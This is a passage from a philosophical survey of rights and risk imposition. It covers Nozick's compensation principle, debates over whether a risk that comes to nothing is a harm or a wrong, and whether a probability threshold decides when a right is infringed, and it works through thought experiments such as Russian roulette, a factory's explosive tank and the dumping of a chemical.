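Nozick also rejects a ban on all boundary crossings without consent, although these arguments might seem to support one. If the law punished every crossing, including accidental ones, even the most careful people could never be sure of avoiding punishment. Consent is also sometimes impossible to get, because nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. In other cases getting it is possible but extremely expensive, as when the only way to ask a man is to persuade him to break off six months of silence in a monastery. Nozick thinks it would be arbitrary to treat these two kinds of case differently, since an act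 may be just as worthwhile in either.

This leaves a limited class of acts that people might do first and pay for afterwards. The act must not cause the kind of fear that assault does, and reaching an agreement beforehand must cost more than settling the compensation later. Nozick does not think these conditions are sufficient, because a small gain in efficiency does not justify crossing someone's boundary. He admits that he has no precise principle for deciding when the benefits are great enough.

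Nozick considers three arrangements for acts that might cross a boundary but might not. A society could forbid the act and punish people for it even when nobody gets hurt. It could allow the act if the agent pays anyone he harms. Or it could require him to pay everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not he harms them. He says the last arrangement is plausible if imposing a risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because it frightens people.

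### Paying before or paying after

Suppose a factory exposes each of 1,000 people to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000. Each person's expected loss is $100, so the factory might pay everyone $100 beforehand. Or it might wait and pay $100,000 to anyone who suffers the loss. Both policies cost the factory $100,000 on average, since the expected number of victims is one. But if the risks are independent, there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody suffers the loss, a 37 per cent chance that one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do.

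| | $100 to everyone beforehand | $100,000 to each victim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's cost with no victims | $100,000 | nothing |
| Factory's cost with one victim | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Factory's cost with two victims | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Each victim | loses $99,900 | loses nothing |
| Everyone else | gains $100 | no change |

If the factory pays beforehand, it knows exactly what it will spend, but the neighbours bear the risk. Paying afterwards shifts the risk to the factory and leaves nobody else worse off. It also seems fairer to the victim, since it is little comfort to them that 999 other people are $100 better off.

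Nozick points out that people who receive the money beforehand can turn one arrangement into the other by pooling it. In this example the pool would contain $100,000, which is enough for one victim but not for two, so the neighbours would do better to insure themselves with a larger company. If the company charges $130 for a policy, then $100 was not full compensation, and the factory would have to pay each neighbour $130 to leave them as well off as before.

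Each policy has practical problems too. To pay beforehand, the factory has to find everyone it endangers and estimate the chance of harm, and Nozick expects the costs of doing this for every risky act to be enormous. To collect afterwards, the victims have to show that the factory caused their losses. This is easy if a boiler lands on someone's roof, but much harder if the harm is an illness with other possible causes.

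### When the victim cannot collect or the factory cannot pay

Now suppose that each of the 1,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The factory can pay a victim's family afterwards, but it cannot pay the victim herself. Nozick suggests that if the law entitles each person's estate to a payment should the factory kill her, she can sell the right to that payment while she is alive. If the payment is $5 million, the right is worth at most $5,000, since there is a one-in-1,000 chance that anyone will collect. A company that buys many such rights might pay her close to that amount, and she gets the money whether or not the factory kills her.

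But this turns payment afterwards into payment beforehand, so it has the same problem. The woman who dies has received $5,000 and lost her life. Nozick concedes that no actual victim would get full compensation, but thinks that each person might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory *ex ante*. Many people might, if the risk is this small. Other risks, such as roulette with five bullets, are too grave to pay for even in advance. And unlike workers who accept higher wages for dangerous jobs, the neighbours were never asked, so one who would have refused the $5,000 still faces the danger.

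The factory might also be unable to pay. Suppose again that each neighbour could lose $100,000, but that the danger comes from a single tank, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding and ruining all 1,000 neighbours at once. Each neighbour faces the same risk as before, but if the tank explodes, the factory will owe $100 million. If everything it owns is worth $1 million, each neighbour will get $1,000, or one per cent of her loss.

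This also affects how careful the owners will be. The expected harm to the neighbours is $100,000, but the owners expect to pay only $1,000, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. A rule that requires payment afterwards gives them good reason to prevent small accidents but very little reason to prevent one large enough to bankrupt the company. The state could require them to insure against the full loss, but a disaster might be too large for any insurer. After an existential catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay or collect, so any payment for imposing such a risk would have to come beforehand.

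Nozick saw that people who cannot pay are a problem for any scheme of compensation. If people may impose risks they couldn't pay for, others bear the losses. But nearly everything we do endangers somebody, so a society that prohibited people from imposing any risk they lacked the money or insurance to cover would not be very free. It might also stop an uninsured person from driving who would never have hurt anyone.

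### Compensating people for giving up a risk

Nozick would let people prohibit some risky acts, but require them to compensate anyone the prohibition disadvantages. He calls this the principle of compensation, and his main example is an epileptic who wants to drive. Almost everyone drives, and it is hard to live without driving in a society built around cars. If others protect themselves by forbidding the epileptic to drive, they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis.

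Suppose taxis would cost him an extra $3,000 a year and his town has 10,000 other residents. If each of them would pay 50 cents a year to be rid of the danger, they can raise $5,000, which is enough to compensate him. If each would pay only 20 cents, they can raise only $2,000. In that case they will not forbid him to drive, and Nozick thinks they shouldn't.

The principle does not require people to compensate everyone they stop from imposing risks. Nozick says that someone who prevents a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him nothing. Residents near a factory also owe its owner nothing for stopping him from using a dangerous process, if he has other profitable ways to run his business. He ends up poorer than he would have been, but at no disadvantage compared with other people who have to earn a living safely. Nozick allows for some odd exceptions. If someone could enjoy life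 only by playing roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers, perhaps the people who stop him should compensate him.

Nozick argues that the townspeople may have a right to stop the epileptic only if they compensate him. He is replying to the objection that nobody could ever owe compensation for a prohibition, since either the townspeople have a right to stop him and owe him nothing, or they have no such right and should leave him alone. Nozick's reply seems correct, and the case resembles that of the sick man who may take his neighbour's drug but must compensate her.

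On Nozick's view, the epileptic is owed only the cost of his disadvantage, while the owner of a field is entitled to bargain for a share of the gains. His reason is that buying someone's promise not to endanger you is not a productive exchange, because it leaves you no better off than if that person had never existed. The same is true when a racketeer charges you for not smashing your windows. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the epileptic, who wants to drive to work and isn't threatening anyone. Nozick can accept this difference, since he thinks the racketeer should get nothing and the epileptic should get his taxi fares.

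The principle of compensation determines what people owe when they prohibit a risk, but not which risks they may prohibit. Nozick says only that the risk must be serious enough, so he has not answered his original question about how slight a risk can violate a right. In the factory example, he does not say whether the owner may pay his neighbours and carry on or they may shut him down.

### Pollution and harmless risks

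Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that theories like Nozick's, which he traces to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, are too strict about pollution, because they count even slight pollution as an infringement, but may be too lax about risks that cause no damage. Under these theories, a factory would need its neighbours' consent for its smoke, but not for a tank that might explode and so far hasn't. Railton thinks this should especially trouble people who believe that Lockean rights express respect for persons, an idea they take from Immanuel Kant, because playing Russian roulette on someone is plainly disrespectful even when the gun doesn't fire.

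Nozick can answer part of this. He thinks a society should permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, including the costs of the pollution, and that the people who benefit should compensate those who suffer. For example, an airport might soundproof the houses around it, pay the owners for any remaining loss of value, and pass the cost on to passengers. For pollution that harms each person only slightly, he suggests allowing lawyers to sue on behalf of the public and keep the money that people do not claim. If a polluter does 20 cents' worth of damage to each of 200 million people, the total is $40 million, but nobody will sue individually over 20 cents.

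This policy is sensible and avoids a ban on all pollution. But a homeowner who would not sell her peace and quiet at any price has to accept what the airport pays her, and most of the appeal of a property right is that the owner can refuse to sell. Railton anticipated this kind of problem in arguing that revised Lockean views lose much of the intuitive appeal of the original. Nozick's proposal also doesn't address the tank, because it covers only damage that pollution actually causes.

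A defender of rights could instead say that the neighbours have a right against certain ways of imposing risks. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, argues for a right against pollution that consists partly of a right against negligent, reckless or intentional risk imposition. This would allow a careful factory owner to emit some smoke but forbid a careless one to keep a leaking tank, even if the tank never explodes. It seems to avoid both of Railton's problems. However, we usually judge negligence by comparing the danger with the cost of preventing it, so what the owner may do with his property would depend on weighing costs and benefits, which libertarians wanted rights to replace.

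### Risks that people impose on one another

Most drivers are also in danger from other drivers. Rabinowitz (1978) argues in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Thomson, that Nozick's solution fails because it ignores this mutual risk. Nozick treats each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another. He also assumes that any principle for dealing with such acts must be one that a person acting alone in the state of nature would have the right to enforce. Rabinowitz thinks Nozick has no good argument for either assumption.

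Suppose a town has 10,000 drivers, each of whom imposes on each resident a one-in-100-million chance of death every year. No single driver gives anyone a reason to worry, but together they expose each resident to a one-in-10,000 chance of death every year, or about one death a year if the town has 10,000 residents. Nozick recognises that small risks can add up in this way, and he thinks forbidding every one of them would be too strict. But in the state of nature nobody has the authority to decide which drivers must stop.

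Rabinowitz recommends choosing a goal and then judging public rules by how close people would come to achieving it if they obeyed the rules. The town might aim to have no more than one death every two years while letting as many people drive as possible, and adopt speed limits and driving tests to achieve this. It is implausible that any individual may make such rules and enforce them on everyone else, so the town also needs a fair way to decide who makes them. Rabinowitz suggests democratic procedures. On this argument, even a minimal state would need such procedures to decide on its rules about risk. He says the argument alone does not refute Nozick's view that only a minimal state is just.

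Nozick could reply that he did consider mutual risks. He discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains as much freedom as he gives up. Nozick objects that a child who dies in an accident has borne the risk without ever getting the benefit. He would also ask where the majority's authority comes from, since he believes that a group has only the rights its members already had as individuals. The people who impose a risk could divide up a limited number of permits among themselves, perhaps at random, but only if they all agreed. Anyone who expected the others to cut back would have a reason not to join.

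On driving, Rabinowitz seems to have the better argument. It is hard to believe that one motorist could stop a town from setting a speed limit by refusing to consent, or that the town would have to pay for his consent. His argument is less persuasive when one side imposes most of the risk. The factory's neighbours do not keep explosive tanks of their own, and the owner may live fifty miles away. Treating this danger as part of a common pool of risks would hide the fact that the owner profits from it while the neighbours bear it. If the neighbours lose a vote on the tank, they may still have a complaint against the owner.

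### Whether these are still rights

Warren objects that Nozick has changed what he means by a right without saying so. On an absolute view of rights, it is always wrong to cross someone's boundary without her informed consent. On what Warren calls a bounded absolute view, there are a few exceptions: when the person could not consent but would have, as when a doctor treats an unconscious passenger on a plane; when a moral catastrophe is imminent; and when the crossing prevents another crossing. On a restricted view, there are further exceptions. Warren argues that Nozick implicitly holds the restricted view, since he lets the protective agency use force on people who have attacked nobody, as long as it offers them compensation.

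He thinks these extra exceptions undermine the whole theory. Small changes in how much risk one accepts, or in how much compensation one considers fair, greatly change what people may do to one another, so rights become one more item in a calculation of costs and benefits. He shares Rothbard's fear that people could then use any remote danger as an excuse for force. He also endorses part of a complaint by the libertarian legal scholar Randy Barnett. Paying a price makes an exchange permissible because the seller agreed to it, but compensation is what someone owes after doing wrong, and the only fair price is the one people agree on. Nozick seems to think an offer of compensation is enough even when the other person refuses it.

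Some of these charges are easier to answer than others. Nozick was open about the change, since he asks at the start of his chapter whether people may cross a boundary if they pay. The philosopher Eric Mack suggested to Warren that Nozick could be read as treating rights as liabilities to pay in some situations and as boundaries in most. If an offer of compensation counted only when the other person accepted it, a dangerous driver could keep his licence by refusing the taxi fares. And although nobody can calculate a fair price for an arm, the cost of taxis is easy to find out.

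Nozick and the bounded view are also closer than they look. Nozick considers letting people cross a boundary and pay later when getting consent is impossible or very expensive, and the bounded view already makes an exception when it is impossible. They still differ over cases where consent is possible but very expensive, and over people who would have said no. But someone who insists on consent whenever it is possible, however expensive, does not obviously take rights more seriously than someone who doesn't.

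Warren would rather rely mostly on the ordinary idea of an aggressive action than on probabilities to decide which risks people may stop. He thinks someone who begins an aggressive action, such as breaking into a house with a gun, gives others a right to defend themselves. But he acknowledges in a note that this approach would not obviously justify prohibitions on drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. The factory's tank is as hard a case for him as the explosive in the cellar was for Rothbard, because the tank's owner has not begun to attack anyone.

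## Is anyone wronged by a risk that comes to nothing?

Suppose the factory's tank never explodes. It stands beside the neighbours' houses for thirty years until the owner has it dismantled, and nobody outside the factory ever learns what was in it. The neighbours keep their health, property and peace of mind. If their lives went exactly as they would have without the tank, it is hard to say what the owner took from them. The same is true of the woman whose neighbour plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps, although most people are much surer that he wrongs her.

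One could defend her complaint by arguing that the risk itself harmed her, or that he wronged her without harming her. Counting risk as a harm would be convenient because harm already plays a large part in theories of law and morality. Bowen mentions John Stuart Mill's view that society may restrict a person's liberty only if his conduct would harm others. Most theories of self-defence also say that the harm a defender causes must be proportionate to the harm she averts. If the chamber is empty, a bystander who breaks the player's arm to stop him averts no harm unless the risk itself counts as one.

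### Do people have an interest in not being at risk?

In *Is risk a harm?*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003) argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who imposes such a risk damages this interest even if no accident follows. One of her examples is a driver who speeds down a small street where children are playing. She reasons that, other things being equal, we would rather not face a chance of harm, and that frustrating someone's preference makes her worse off. This would explain how someone put at risk while asleep can be harmed without feeling anything, since people can frustrate our preferences without our knowing, as when a friend gives away a secret.

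Bowen replies that we usually want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid the harms they might lead to. Suppose Dan wants it to snow only so that he can ski. If it snows but he doesn't go skiing, the snow does him no good. Likewise, if the sleeper wants not to be at risk only because she wants not to be shot, then frustrating that desire doesn't harm her when nobody shoots her. Bowen accepts that a few people might dislike risk for its own sake. But then roulette would harm only them, and it seems just as wrong to play it on anyone else.

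Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when the harm of being put at risk would occur. In his example, Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, connected to a gun that points at Adam, who notices nothing. The gun will fire if ball 13 comes out. There is no risk before she turns the machine on, and none once a ball has come out, because the outcome is then settled. So the harm would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. But someone who could predict the draw perfectly and knew that ball 13 would stay in would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, if she were acting in Adam's interests.

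Nobody has such foresight, and a guardian without it would pay a great deal to remove the risk, but she would do so to keep Adam from being shot. His interest in not being shot explains everything she does, so we don't need a separate interest in not being at risk.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues similarly that my interest in your not trying to injure me derives from my interest in not being injured. He thinks only setbacks to core interests, such as life, health and freedom of movement, are harms. If you try to injure me and fail, you set back only the derived interest, so you have not harmed me. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, objects that Perry starts by assuming that the attempt sets back no core interest, which is the point in dispute. This criticism is fair, but anyone who makes it has to name a core interest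 that a risk sets back even when it comes to nothing. Oberdiek proposes autonomy and Placani proposes dignity.

### Losing safe options

Oberdiek follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of acceptable options. If I set a trap on a path, I take away your option of walking there safely, even if you go another way and never find out. If a bullet just misses the left side of your head, you were not free to move left safely.

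Oberdiek seems right about traps. If someone secretly mined eight of the ten paths out of a village, the villagers would have fewer safe ways to leave, even if nobody stepped on a mine. His view also fits the case of the factory's tank, which for thirty years made the neighbours' homes less safe to live in.

The appeal to lost options suits roulette much less well. Bowen asks what valuable option the player takes from a woman who is asleep. Killing her would have taken away all her future choices, but if the gun doesn't fire, she wakes up with every option she had the night before. Placani imagines someone shooting at a person in a coma, who has no options to lose, and Bowen adds babies and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Playing roulette on them is surely no better. Even a victim who has options would not complain mainly about losing one. As Placani says, what matters to the target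 of an attempted murder is that someone tried to kill her and could have succeeded.

Rowe also objects to Oberdiek's measuring risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. Suppose Beth reasonably believes she has loaded one live round into a six-shooter, but she has loaded a blank. She aims at Adam and pulls the trigger. On her evidence there was a one-in-six chance of killing him, but he would have been unhurt whichever chamber came up. Rowe concludes that such a risk exists only in Beth's mind and so cannot remove any of Adam's options. That is a little unfair to Oberdiek, since what it is reasonable to believe on some evidence is not just a fact about Beth's mind. But the example still counts against his view, because Adam could have sat safely on his bench, however good Beth's reasons were for thinking otherwise.

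### Being made a target

Placani makes the more limited claim that some risks, but not all, are harms. She concentrates on people who, wanting to harm someone, increase the chance of that harm without the person's consent. Suppose a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off because her daughter has treated her as a target, which denies her equal standing as a person and sets back her interest in dignity. On this view, the mother is harmed even if she never finds out, and she has a complaint whether or not her daughter fires.

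This describes well what is wrong with attempted murder, but it may not cover Russian roulette. Placani distinguishes people who intend harm from people who intend only danger, such as a man who puts obstacles on a race track to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A roulette player who enjoys the suspense and hopes for an empty chamber is more like this man than like the daughter. Placani allows that reckless and negligent acts can also damage dignity, but doesn't say which ones do. The account is even harder to apply to the factory owner, who only wants somewhere to keep his chemicals.

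Bowen thinks Placani has the explanation backwards. Playing roulette on someone is disrespectful because we already owe it to her not to endanger her, so the disrespect can't explain why we owe it. He also points out that a justified act can harm someone without disrespecting her, as when a victim injures her attacker in self-defence. Placani's view therefore implies that a risk is harmful only if it is unjustified, although the injury it threatens would be harmful either way. Rowe adds that Beth insults Adam just as much when she has loaded a blank by mistake. If the insult is the same whether or not he is in danger, it may well harm him, but the risk is not what harms him.

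### Adding the risk to the injury

Bowen has another argument against the view that risk is a harm. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 50 per cent chance of an electric shock and another to a 25 per cent chance of the same shock. If a risk is harmful, a greater risk is presumably more harmful. Suppose the shock counts as 100 units of harm and each risk counts as the shock multiplied by its probability, which makes the risks 50 and 25 units. If both victims get the shock, the first has suffered 150 units in total and the second 125. But most of us would say that they have suffered equal harm, because they have had the same shock.

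Finkelstein and Placani both answer that when the injury happens, the harm of the risk becomes part of the harm of the injury and is not added to it. Placani compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. On this view, each victim has suffered 100 units of harm, but this creates a new problem.

| | 50 per cent chance | 25 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
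| Harm if there is a shock, with the risk added | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if there is a shock, with the risk absorbed | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with the risk absorbed | 50 | 75 |

If the shock absorbs the risk, it makes the first victim worse off by 50 units and the second by 75. It is hard to see why the same shock should do more damage to someone who was less likely to get it.

The argument seems decisive against the view that harm rises with probability, but Placani doesn't have to accept that view. A murderer with a one-in-four chance of success shows his victim no more respect than one with an even chance, so Placani could say that both victims have suffered the same insult as well as the same shock. But then the size of the harm no longer depends on the size of the risk, and it is hard to resist Rowe's conclusion that the harm lies in how the victim is treated.

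### Wrongs without harm

The roulette player may still have done something wrong. If a lodger secretly reads his landlady's letters and puts them back as they were, he wrongs her even if her life goes on just as before, because he owed it to her not to read them. Placani reports that Perry himself allows that imposing a risk might be a wrong, though not a harm. Rowe agrees that a drunk driver who narrowly misses an unsuspecting pedestrian plausibly wrongs the pedestrian. He adds that such wrongs are less serious because they are not harms, but this is doubtful, since playing roulette on a sleeper seems much worse than many harmful acts, such as slapping her.

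The distinction matters in law too. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that imposing a risk, understood as a frequency, should be neither a crime nor grounds for a civil lawsuit, at least if people can be liable only for harmful conduct. One can accept his reasoning and conclude instead that people should sometimes be liable for conduct that harms nobody, as drunk drivers who get home safely already are under criminal law.

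We still need to know why the player owes the sleeper this duty, since breaking it leaves her no worse off. Many philosophers think that rights exist to protect people's interests. Bowen suggests that they protect us from harms that could easily have happened as well as from those that do. He borrows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's comparison of a ball at the bottom of a hole with one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but the slightest breeze would blow the second one off. Bowen proposes that a person has a right that someone do his duty only if his failing to do it would make her worse off in at least one "close world", meaning a course of events very similar to the actual one. The loss must also be serious enough to justify the duty. The bullet could easily have been in the firing chamber, so the player violates the sleeper's right even though she is no worse off.

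This view fits what we would naturally tell the player, that he could have killed her. It handles Beth's blank less well. She could easily have killed Adam if she took the blank from a box that also contained live rounds, but not if there were only blanks in the house, yet her behaviour seems equally objectionable in both cases. Bowen mentions an alternative that handles both, on which our rights depend on what the evidence supports. The relation between close worlds and probabilities is also unclear. If Beth's lottery machine held a billion balls, the world in which number 13 comes out would still differ from ours only in how the balls tumbled, so we would need a separate account of how probable a harm must be.

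### Are risk and harm the same conduct?

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, thinks that much of this debate rests on a mistake. (Charles Fried, whose proposal about normal risks Nozick discussed, is a different author.) Rights theorists often treat causing harm and imposing a risk as two kinds of conduct, and then wonder how the second can be wrong. Thomson, for example, said it was not obvious that she had infringed anyone's right by playing a harmless round of roulette. Fried replies that the two are the same conduct, viewed before the event as imposing a risk and after it as causing harm.

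Suppose two drivers go through a town at the same speed and with the same care. One gets home without incident, and the other hits a child who runs into the road. Neither could have used a duty not to injure anyone to decide how fast to drive, because neither knew whether he would injure someone. Like an absolute ban on aggression, such a duty must forbid either all driving or only the driving that turns out to injure someone. If it forbids only the driving that injures someone, a driver violates it only when it is too late for him to do otherwise.

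Fried's main example is a vaccine that could prevent AIDS but carries a low risk of death. A regulator compares the costs and benefits and approves it. In the first year it saves thousands of people and kills one, whose family sues. Suppose the court says that the company had a duty not to injure, and broke it when the patient died. If the court means only that the company must compensate the family, its ruling does not contradict the regulator's approval. But if it means that the company should not have sold the vaccine, the company has conflicting answers from the regulator and the court about whether to go on selling it.

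Fried blames the confusion largely on thinking about harm through private lawsuits. People usually sue after they have been hurt, so courts mostly see risks that have caused harm. Building inspectors and drug regulators act beforehand, and nobody thinks they should wait to see whether a scaffold collapses before deciding whether it is safe. Fried finds it ironic that people who believe in rights should adopt a theory that cannot condemn an act until someone gets hurt. They generally think that preventing a violation is better than compensating the victim afterwards, but under this theory the victim can only be compensated.

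She also rejects attempts to fill the gap with additional rights. Some philosophers say that a risky act can violate a right against being treated with contempt. That might cover attempted murder, but someone who drives at 45 miles an hour in a 30 zone needn't feel contempt for anyone. Even in the case of a loaded gun, Fried thinks the central wrong is that the gunman could have killed you. If so, the right against contempt can't replace a judgement that the danger was too great, because it depends on that judgement. Other philosophers say that harm is wrongful only when someone is at fault. But they usually explain fault as a failure to take reasonable precautions, which raises the same problem as Lercher's right against negligence, since what is reasonable depends on costs and benefits. She argues that these philosophers therefore either have no rule about which risks people may impose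 or take their rule from cost-benefit analysis.

### How rights theorists can answer

Fried excludes intentional harms and criminally reckless conduct because nearly everyone agrees that the world would be better without them. A rights theorist could therefore accept her conclusion about ordinary risks and still say that the roulette player violates a right. But this account of rights would not cover the risks from driving, vaccines and factories, which make up most of the risks we need a theory for.

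It is better to accept that causing harm and imposing a risk are the same conduct, and that rights apply to it before the outcome is known. McCarthy does this, and Fried agrees that people who think in terms of expected harm can easily explain why imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm results. One can then treat compensation separately, as Fried recommends. McCarthy has also suggested that people should be liable for imposing risks of harm. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend this idea against the objection that it conflicts with central features of negligence law, which they attribute to Perry and the philosopher Arthur Ripstein.

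The remaining problem is to say which risks people may impose, without simply adding up everyone's harms and benefits. Some cases don't require this. Suppose the vaccine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each person who takes it, and protects her from a disease that would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing her. Each person is safer with the vaccine, so the company can justify it to her by appealing to her own interests. This justification holds even for someone the vaccine kills, since it was the better choice for her when she took it.

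This answer doesn't work for the tank, because the neighbours bear the danger while the owner and his customers get the benefit. In such a case, a rights theorist can require the benefit to be much greater than the danger. Suppose we should expect the tank to kill one neighbour and to save three patients elsewhere by making a drug cheaper. The owner may keep it if we simply count lives, but not if he must do twenty times as much good as harm, to use Sobel's illustrative figure. The rights theorist's requirement therefore differs from cost-benefit analysis in what it permits.

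Fried would still call this a form of aggregation, a term she applies to any rule that weighs one person's losses against other people's gains, unless the weights are large enough to act as near-absolute limits. The dispute is partly about labels. Whatever the rule is called, a neighbour who can demand twenty times as much good has much more protection than one whose life counts the same as anyone else's. But Fried is right to ask for the content of the rule. Neither McCarthy's "sufficiently" nor Sobel's twenty comes from an argument about what rights are, so the owner of the tank knows that he needs a very good reason to keep it next to other people's houses, but not how good that reason must be.

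## How probable must a harm be before a right is infringed?

The factory owner needs a good reason for keeping his tank beside other people's houses, while a man making toast hardly needs one, although his toaster also gives his neighbour some chance of dying. The obvious explanation is that the tank is much more dangerous. The High Risk Thesis accordingly holds that everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm above some threshold, and that nobody has a right against smaller risks.

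In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson rejects both the High Risk Thesis and the stricter Risk Thesis, under which every risk of harm infringes a right. McKerlie also rejects the Risk Thesis, while McCarthy defends it.

A threshold matches how most of us treat small dangers. Smith writes elsewhere that before a short, familiar drive he would not seriously consider whether he might cause a fatal accident. Risk managers call dangers this small *de minimis*, and some use a numerical threshold to decide which dangers to ignore.

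Thomson thought that any probability threshold would be vague. This is a weak objection by itself, since many useful distinctions are vague. McCarthy doesn't press it, because his own theory also leaves a lot to intuition. Instead, he asks why we should want a threshold at all. Two examples suggest that a threshold gives the wrong answers.

### Many revolvers and many neighbours

Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. A man has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers and puts a single bullet in one of them. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. He has a one-in-100,000 chance of picking the loaded revolver and then a one-in-six chance of firing the bullet, so the chance that he kills her is one in 600,000. This is below the threshold, so under the High Risk Thesis he infringes no right of hers. But Smith thinks this game, which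 he calls low-risk Russian roulette, has all the same signs of an infringement as the ordinary game.

A lower threshold would cover this game but not the same game with more revolvers. With 200 million revolvers, the chance of death is one in 1.2 billion, about the same as Smith's estimate for the toaster. Any threshold low enough to give the neighbour a right against this version of roulette would probably also give her a right against the use of a toaster. Our intuitions about 200 million revolvers may not be very reliable, since nobody can picture that many. Our judgement about 100,000 seems much firmer, and that case is already a problem for a threshold of one in 500,000.

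With a threshold, whether a right is infringed also depends on how we count acts. McCarthy imagines a man who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure and each time gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. One drive falls below a threshold of one in 500,000, but three drives together exceed it. If we count each drive separately, he could drive past Jones every Sunday for the rest of his life without infringing her right, but so could someone who plays low-risk roulette on her every night. If we count a month's driving as one act, the Sunday driver does infringe her right.

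The other example concerns pollution. McCarthy adapted it from McKerlie, and Smith gives it somewhat different numbers. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He could dispose of it safely, but that is expensive, so he considers dumping it either in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river with a million people downstream. The neighbour would face a one-in-1,000 chance of harm from the pond. Each person downstream would face a one-in-a-million chance of harm from the river. If these million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person comes to harm is

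1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of harm to each person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that somebody comes to harm | 0.1 per cent | about 63 per cent |
| Expected number of victims | 0.001 | 1 |
| People whose risk exceeds 1 in 500,000 | 1 | none |

With the threshold at one in 500,000, the man infringes his neighbour's right if he uses the pond and infringes nobody's right if he uses the river. Other things being equal, he should therefore choose the river, even though using it would be expected to harm a thousand times as many people. This is surely wrong, since anyone could then endanger people without infringing their rights by spreading the risk across enough of them.

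According to *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project description, McKerlie thought that rights theories would generally recommend spreading risks thinly in this way. The theories could avoid this by giving the million people a right as a group, but rights theorists usually insist that rights belong to individuals. It would also be odd if the people downstream had a serious complaint together when none of them had one individually.

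### If every risk infringes a right

McCarthy concludes that we should drop the threshold and accept the Risk Thesis. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a one-in-100 chance of a 100-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain harm of one unit. The greater the burden, the more good an act must do to be permissible. An ordinary drive does enough good to justify the slight danger it causes. Speeding usually doesn't, though it might if the driver is taking a critically injured person to hospital. Exposing somebody to high levels of radiation imposes so great a burden that normally no amount of good would justify it.

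This account gives the right answer about the chemical. Smith explains the result by counting infringements, since the river involves a million and the pond only one. But we also need to weight each infringement by its burden. If each person downstream faced a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm, there would still be a million infringements, but the expected number of victims would be only a millionth, far lower than for the pond. In the original example, each person downstream bears a thousandth of the burden that the neighbour would bear, and there are a million of them, so the total burden is a thousand times as great.

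Adding up burdens like this is controversial among people who believe in rights, because the same method might let a great many small benefits outweigh one person's life. McCarthy concedes that nobody has a complete theory of how rights combine, and he doesn't treat the example as decisive. But he thinks it is natural to say that using the river is wrong because the rights of the million people combine into a stronger constraint. The High Risk Thesis rules out this explanation because it implies that they have no such rights.

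McCarthy also argues that people who impose even very small risks must sometimes compensate those who are harmed as a result, which is hard to explain if imposing the risk infringed no right. The Risk Thesis explains this easily, but it seems to imply that drivers owe something to everyone they pass. McCarthy replies that a guarantee to pay for any harm already compensates people for bearing the risk. For a one-in-10,000 risk, this requires on average only one payment for every 10,000 people exposed, instead of a payment to each of them. The reply works well for damage such as a dented car, but the guarantee is the same arrangement as the factory's promise to pay its victims afterwards, and has the same weakness when somebody dies.

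### Does this make rights too cheap?

The Risk Thesis implies that people constantly infringe one another's rights in trivial ways, which Thomson counted against it. Smith similarly objects that a right is hardly worth having if a wish for toast can outweigh it. Some writers call this problem the cheapening of rights, and Smith cites the philosopher Fei Song on it.

McCarthy suspects that we dislike trivial infringements only because we still half believe, mistakenly, that rights are absolute. He adds that the Risk Thesis is part of a philosophical theory, and that people who argue in public about what others may do needn't put their complaints in its terms. He also thinks that most of us don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough, so accepting the thesis might increase our respect for rights.

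Smith replies that a person can object without being an absolutist. They could agree that a dying man may take his neighbour's drug and still insist that a small pleasure is never the right kind of reason to infringe a right.

Property rights give some support to Smith's view. Suppose a man goes into his neighbour's kitchen while she is on holiday and takes a pinch of salt for his egg. The salt is worth perhaps a twentieth of a cent, and she will never miss it. If we value a life at $5 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing her by using his toaster is a burden of half a cent, ten times the value of the salt. On McCarthy's measure, using the toaster therefore needs the better justification. But most of us would say that the man may make toast for pleasure and may not take the salt for pleasure. McCarthy does think that people should ask permission when asking is easy, but that doesn't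 explain the difference, because the neighbour is away. He also holds that the man may not take even a small amount of her drug just to enjoy himself. The comparison suggests that we treat the danger from a toaster as no infringement at all, rather than as a small infringement with a small justification.

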